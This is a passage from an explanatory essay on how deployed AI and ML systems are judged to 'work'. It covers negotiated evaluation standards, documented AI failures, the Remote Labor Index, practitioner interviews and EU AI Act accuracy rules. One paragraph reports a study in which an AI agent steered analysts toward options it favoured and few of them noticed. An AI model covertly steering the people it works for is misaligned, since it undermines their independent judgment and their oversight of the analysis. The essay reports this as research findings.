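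Without guidance, the five newest models avoided the mistake in 23% of their answers about child welfare, 2% about healthcare and 78% about job training. In 57% of the child-welfare answers, they mentioned the problem without fixing it in the code. When the request explained in ordinary language how the decision affected the outcome and how people would use the predictions, the models got it right in 448 of 450 answers. Zhang and Coston did not test for poor proxies like CarCorp's, but their result suggests that a model's choice of target depends heavily on how well someone describes the purpose.

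People may not correct the choice afterwards. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts an AI agent that favoured one of two defensible options, chosen by coin flip, at each of four decisions about the analysis. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, and only 15% of them mentioned the agent when they later explained their choices.

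## What this means for evaluating and governing deployed systems

If people inside a company negotiate whether a system works, outsiders may seem to have no right to say that it doesn't. On this view, an inspector who called the churn model a failure would only be adding another opinion to those of Parth, Jasper and Martin, which would benefit anyone selling a bad product.

The objection confuses who chose the standard with whether the system meets it. People can negotiate the standard because it depends on what they want the system for. Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, compare asking whether a model is good to asking whether a glass is good. A parent worried about broken glass and an employee pouring wine for the boss will choose different glasses. But once somebody has said that the glass must survive a fall, anyone can test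 that by dropping it.

*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over the standard used to test a system. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's facial recognition software to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of them. Amazon replied that police should accept only matches with at least 95% or 99% confidence, a stricter setting than the default the ACLU had used. This reply challenged the standard but left the test result in place. Amazon had itself used settings of 80% or 85% in blog posts and sales campaigns, so an outsider could hold the company to a standard it had chosen.

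A fixed standard makes a claim testable, but someone still has to collect the evidence, which isn't always easy. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam in the UK. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the British government began cancelling visas. Experts later disagreed about the error rate, with estimates from 1% to 30%. If those rates apply to the tests marked invalid, ETS was wrong about between roughly 340 and 10,200 of them. Everyone knew what the software was for, but there was apparently too little independent evidence of who had spoken on each recording.

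Outsiders can also criticise the standard itself, because knowing how people agreed on it doesn't show that it is good. For example, a model that predicts arrests well may meet its developers' standard and still predict crime poorly.

### Whether the product functions at all

Raji and colleagues think regulators should first ask whether a product does what it is supposed to do. They argue that debates about fairness, explanation and misuse often assume that it does. People can weigh a working product's benefits against its drawbacks, but Raji and colleagues think a product that doesn't work should not be on the market.

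Their evidence comes from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, compiled with the help of journalists. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology claimed to be AI or data-driven and its failure had reportedly caused harm. They then sorted the failures into four groups:

- Impossible tasks, such as judging from a face whether someone is a criminal. They also include much predictive policing here, because accurate records of when and where all crimes happen don't exist.
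- Engineering failures, which include bad design, faulty implementation and missing safety features. The state of Idaho built a formula for limiting disability assistance after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors.
- Failures after deployment, when a system meets conditions or uses its developers didn't plan for. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.
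- Communication failures, in which companies make false or exaggerated claims. ScaleFactor sold software that would supposedly replace accountants, while dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

These cases show many ways a system can fail, but not how often systems fail, because Raji and colleagues selected cases of failure from a collection of controversies.

They also had trouble defining functionality, and found three definitions incomplete. The first, "fitness for a product's intended use", doesn't help when the intended use is impossible. The second is that a product lives up to its vendor's claims, but the vendor may have promised too little to solve the problem. The third is that a product meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it, but this brings in wider ethical concerns that have little to do with performance.

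The definition based on expectations is the closest to what Passi and Sengers mean by "working". Raji and colleagues agree that expectations differ between groups and that people can contest them. They cite Passi and Sengers when listing the choices developers make, such as how to set evaluation criteria. But they emphasise that claims about performance are often easier to measure than other harms, and that a measured failure is hard to argue away. People can still accept a system that has plainly failed its test, as New York's transit authority did when it went ahead with facial recognition after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%.

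Their approach has a practical advantage, since the law already deals with products that don't work. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims without proving intent to deceive. If a seller knows what a buyer needs a product for, and the buyer relies on the seller's judgment, the sale can carry an implied warranty that the product is fit for that purpose. The product is then judged by the buyer's need, even if its engineers agreed on a different standard.

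These remedies fit a product that one company sells to another better than a model built in-house. DeltaTribe's analysts got their predictions from a team in the same corporate group, and there were no advertised claims to check them against. Nobody can say whether the churn model functions until someone chooses between Jasper's goal of reaching every customer who would leave and the data science team's goal of avoiding wasted calls. Raji and colleagues are right that a regulator should test performance early, but the result won't mean much until the regulator finds out whose standard the test uses.

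Their view of AI is partly out of date. In 2022 they said it was extremely premature to worry about AI too capable to control, and one of their examples was a language model in Google's search engine that missed the word "not" in advice about seizures. AI systems can now complete a growing share of paid freelance projects to a professional standard. There is still good reason to check products, because a more capable model still can't learn from crime records that nobody has, and a company can still exaggerate what it sells.

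### A professional's work as the reference point

The evidence for that progress also depends on a chosen standard. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 freelance projects, such as designs, animations and data analyses, and the work a human professional had produced for each. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, received the same instructions and files. Human judges decided whether the agent's work was at least as good as the professional's and whether a "reasonable client" would accept it.

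The researchers first tried detailed scoring lists for each project. They found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to an overall judgment with a written reason.

The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The published test stayed the same, so the increase is evidence about the systems. At DeltaTribe, by contrast, the company changed how it looked at the scores while the scores themselves stayed the same.

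A different reference point would give a different impression. A draft that saves a designer half a day counts as a failure if a client wouldn't accept it as finished work. Mazeika and colleagues also ranked agents against one another, and so could see steady improvement while nearly all the work was still failing.

They disclose that the final set covers 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance site Upwork. It excludes work that people can judge only after a wait, such as improving a website's search ranking, and projects that require interaction with other people. The test's instructions are also fixed, whereas a real client may change them halfway through. The score therefore reflects little of the negotiation that Passi and Sengers studied.

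The judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence that "reasonable client" is a clear standard. Only 2.5% of the work passed, and two judges who each passed 2.5% at random would agree about 95% of the time. Agreement at today's higher scores would be more informative.

### How product teams judge their own systems

Companies that build products on language models often have no such standard to start from. *Results-Actionability Gap* is based on interviews with 19 practitioners, each lasting 45 to 60 minutes, between February and May 2025. The practitioners worked in fields such as healthcare, law and education, for organisations ranging from fewer than five people to more than 500. Most built on other companies' models.

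Twelve practitioners said they started with "vibe checks", trying the product to see whether the answers felt right. Fifteen relied on experts, such as lawyers who checked legal answers. Thirteen had tried automated tests, but none had found them as reliable as they wanted. One practitioner recalled a trial in which the technical staff saw a bug but the user was delighted, because the system had done just what the user wanted.

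Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, which is the gap the study's title refers to. A tester told one team that its chatbot sounded patronising. The team believed the tester but didn't know whether to change the instructions to the model, the length of the answers or something else. The cause of a low score can be just as hard to find, because the fault may be in the model, the documents the system retrieves or the way the parts interact.

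One team had to choose a measure that designers, engineers and product managers could all accept. It settled on "groundedness", meaning whether the customer's documents support an answer, because this was the option people rejected least. The practitioner then asked what the team would do if the product scored 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product over a bad score, but nobody answered. The team had agreed on a measure but not on a pass mark or what would happen if the product missed it, so no result could have counted as failure.

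This supports Passi and Sengers's account of negotiation and extends it to newer technology. It is weaker support for the study's own suggestion that vibe checks may be a necessary adaptation to language models. Interviews can show that practitioners value these checks, but not that the checks find the faults that matter. Testing that would require comparing early impressions with what later happened to users. The researchers also recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so they may have reached people who already cared about evaluation and missed teams that do none.

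### Who decides what accuracy is "appropriate"

The European Union's AI Act adds legal requirements to companies' own judgments about whether a system works. These requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, such systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

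These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already in use by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Passi and Sengers found that a system's meaning can shift through many small fixes. The amended paragraph doesn't specify whether such fixes can add up to a significant change.

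The company that provides a system has considerable influence over its intended purpose. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the amending law describes a safety function as an intended purpose that the provider determines. It excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance. For AI inside products, the provider's description of the purpose can therefore help determine whether the system counts as high-risk.

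Article 15 specifies no metrics or numbers, though the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the Act doesn't clearly define those three terms. European standards could supply some of the detail, but they are late, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the new deadlines will apply whether or not the standards are ready. Until the standards are ready, providers will probably decide internally what level is "appropriate", much as the companies in the earlier sections did, though an authority may later disagree.

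Having to name the metric would still be an improvement. At DeltaTribe, it would have shown the business staff that "accuracy" meant precision.

Suppose a European company built CarCorp's model and the EU AI Act treated it as credit scoring. The company could truthfully declare a precision of 76%, but that figure would not show that the test left out everyone with a score near 500. An authority might find the omission through the Act's articles on data and documentation. Whether 76% is appropriate would depend on the model's stated purpose.

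### What an evaluator could ask to see

The cases suggest some questions for anyone judging a deployed system from outside. These questions are inferences from the studies, and none of the researchers proposed them as a checklist.

- What did people compare the system with? The churn team compared its 30% with zero, when it needed the share of all customers who leave.
- Which metrics did the team reject, and had it already seen the scores? A metric chosen afterwards is weaker evidence, even if it suits the work better.
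- Which cases are missing from the test data, and will the system meet them in use? At CarCorp this would have exposed the deleted band.
- How has the goal changed since the project began? CarCorp started with better leads for dealers and ended with credit scores above 500.
- Who agreed that the system was good enough, and who had no say? Loan applicants had no part in the decisions that Passi and Barocas describe.
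- Which parts come from other companies, and has the team repeated its tests since those parts last changed? If a supplier has replaced the model, last year's results describe a different system.

The groundedness case also raises the question of what result would make the company withdraw the system. If nobody can name one, the evaluation doesn't affect whether the system stays in use.

An evaluator with little time should start by asking which cases are missing and what the score is being compared with. Missing cases or a poor comparison can make a correctly calculated score misleading, and a short answer may be enough to reveal the problem.

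Keeping such records takes work. Only six of the 19 practitioners described documenting and sharing their methods, and one said that people aren't used to it. But the records can help the builders too. That practitioner's team recorded why it had chosen its measures so that it wouldn't have to start again on the next project. The effort should depend on the stakes. A list of clients to phone needs perhaps a page, while a model that affects who can get a loan needs much more.

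Outsiders also need access. Raji and colleagues note that companies rarely share the results of internal audits. The EU's amended law allows its AI Office to order companies to explain the systems the office supervises and to keep documents about them. But the office can't recover the reasons for a decision if nobody wrote them down.

The more serious risk is that the records become a formality. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes-or-no item on whether a company has documented its system's accuracy and another, which requires judgment, on whether that accuracy suits the intended use. A busy inspector will be tempted to check only the first. Teams may also write a tidy account afterwards, or stop recording rejected options once they know an inspector will read about them.

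Evaluators can reduce this risk by retesting a few claims instead of reading every document. They could have asked for results that paperwork alone couldn't provide, such as a separate measure of how well CarCorp's system worked for people with credit scores near 500, and the share of customers on a random DeltaTribe list who left.
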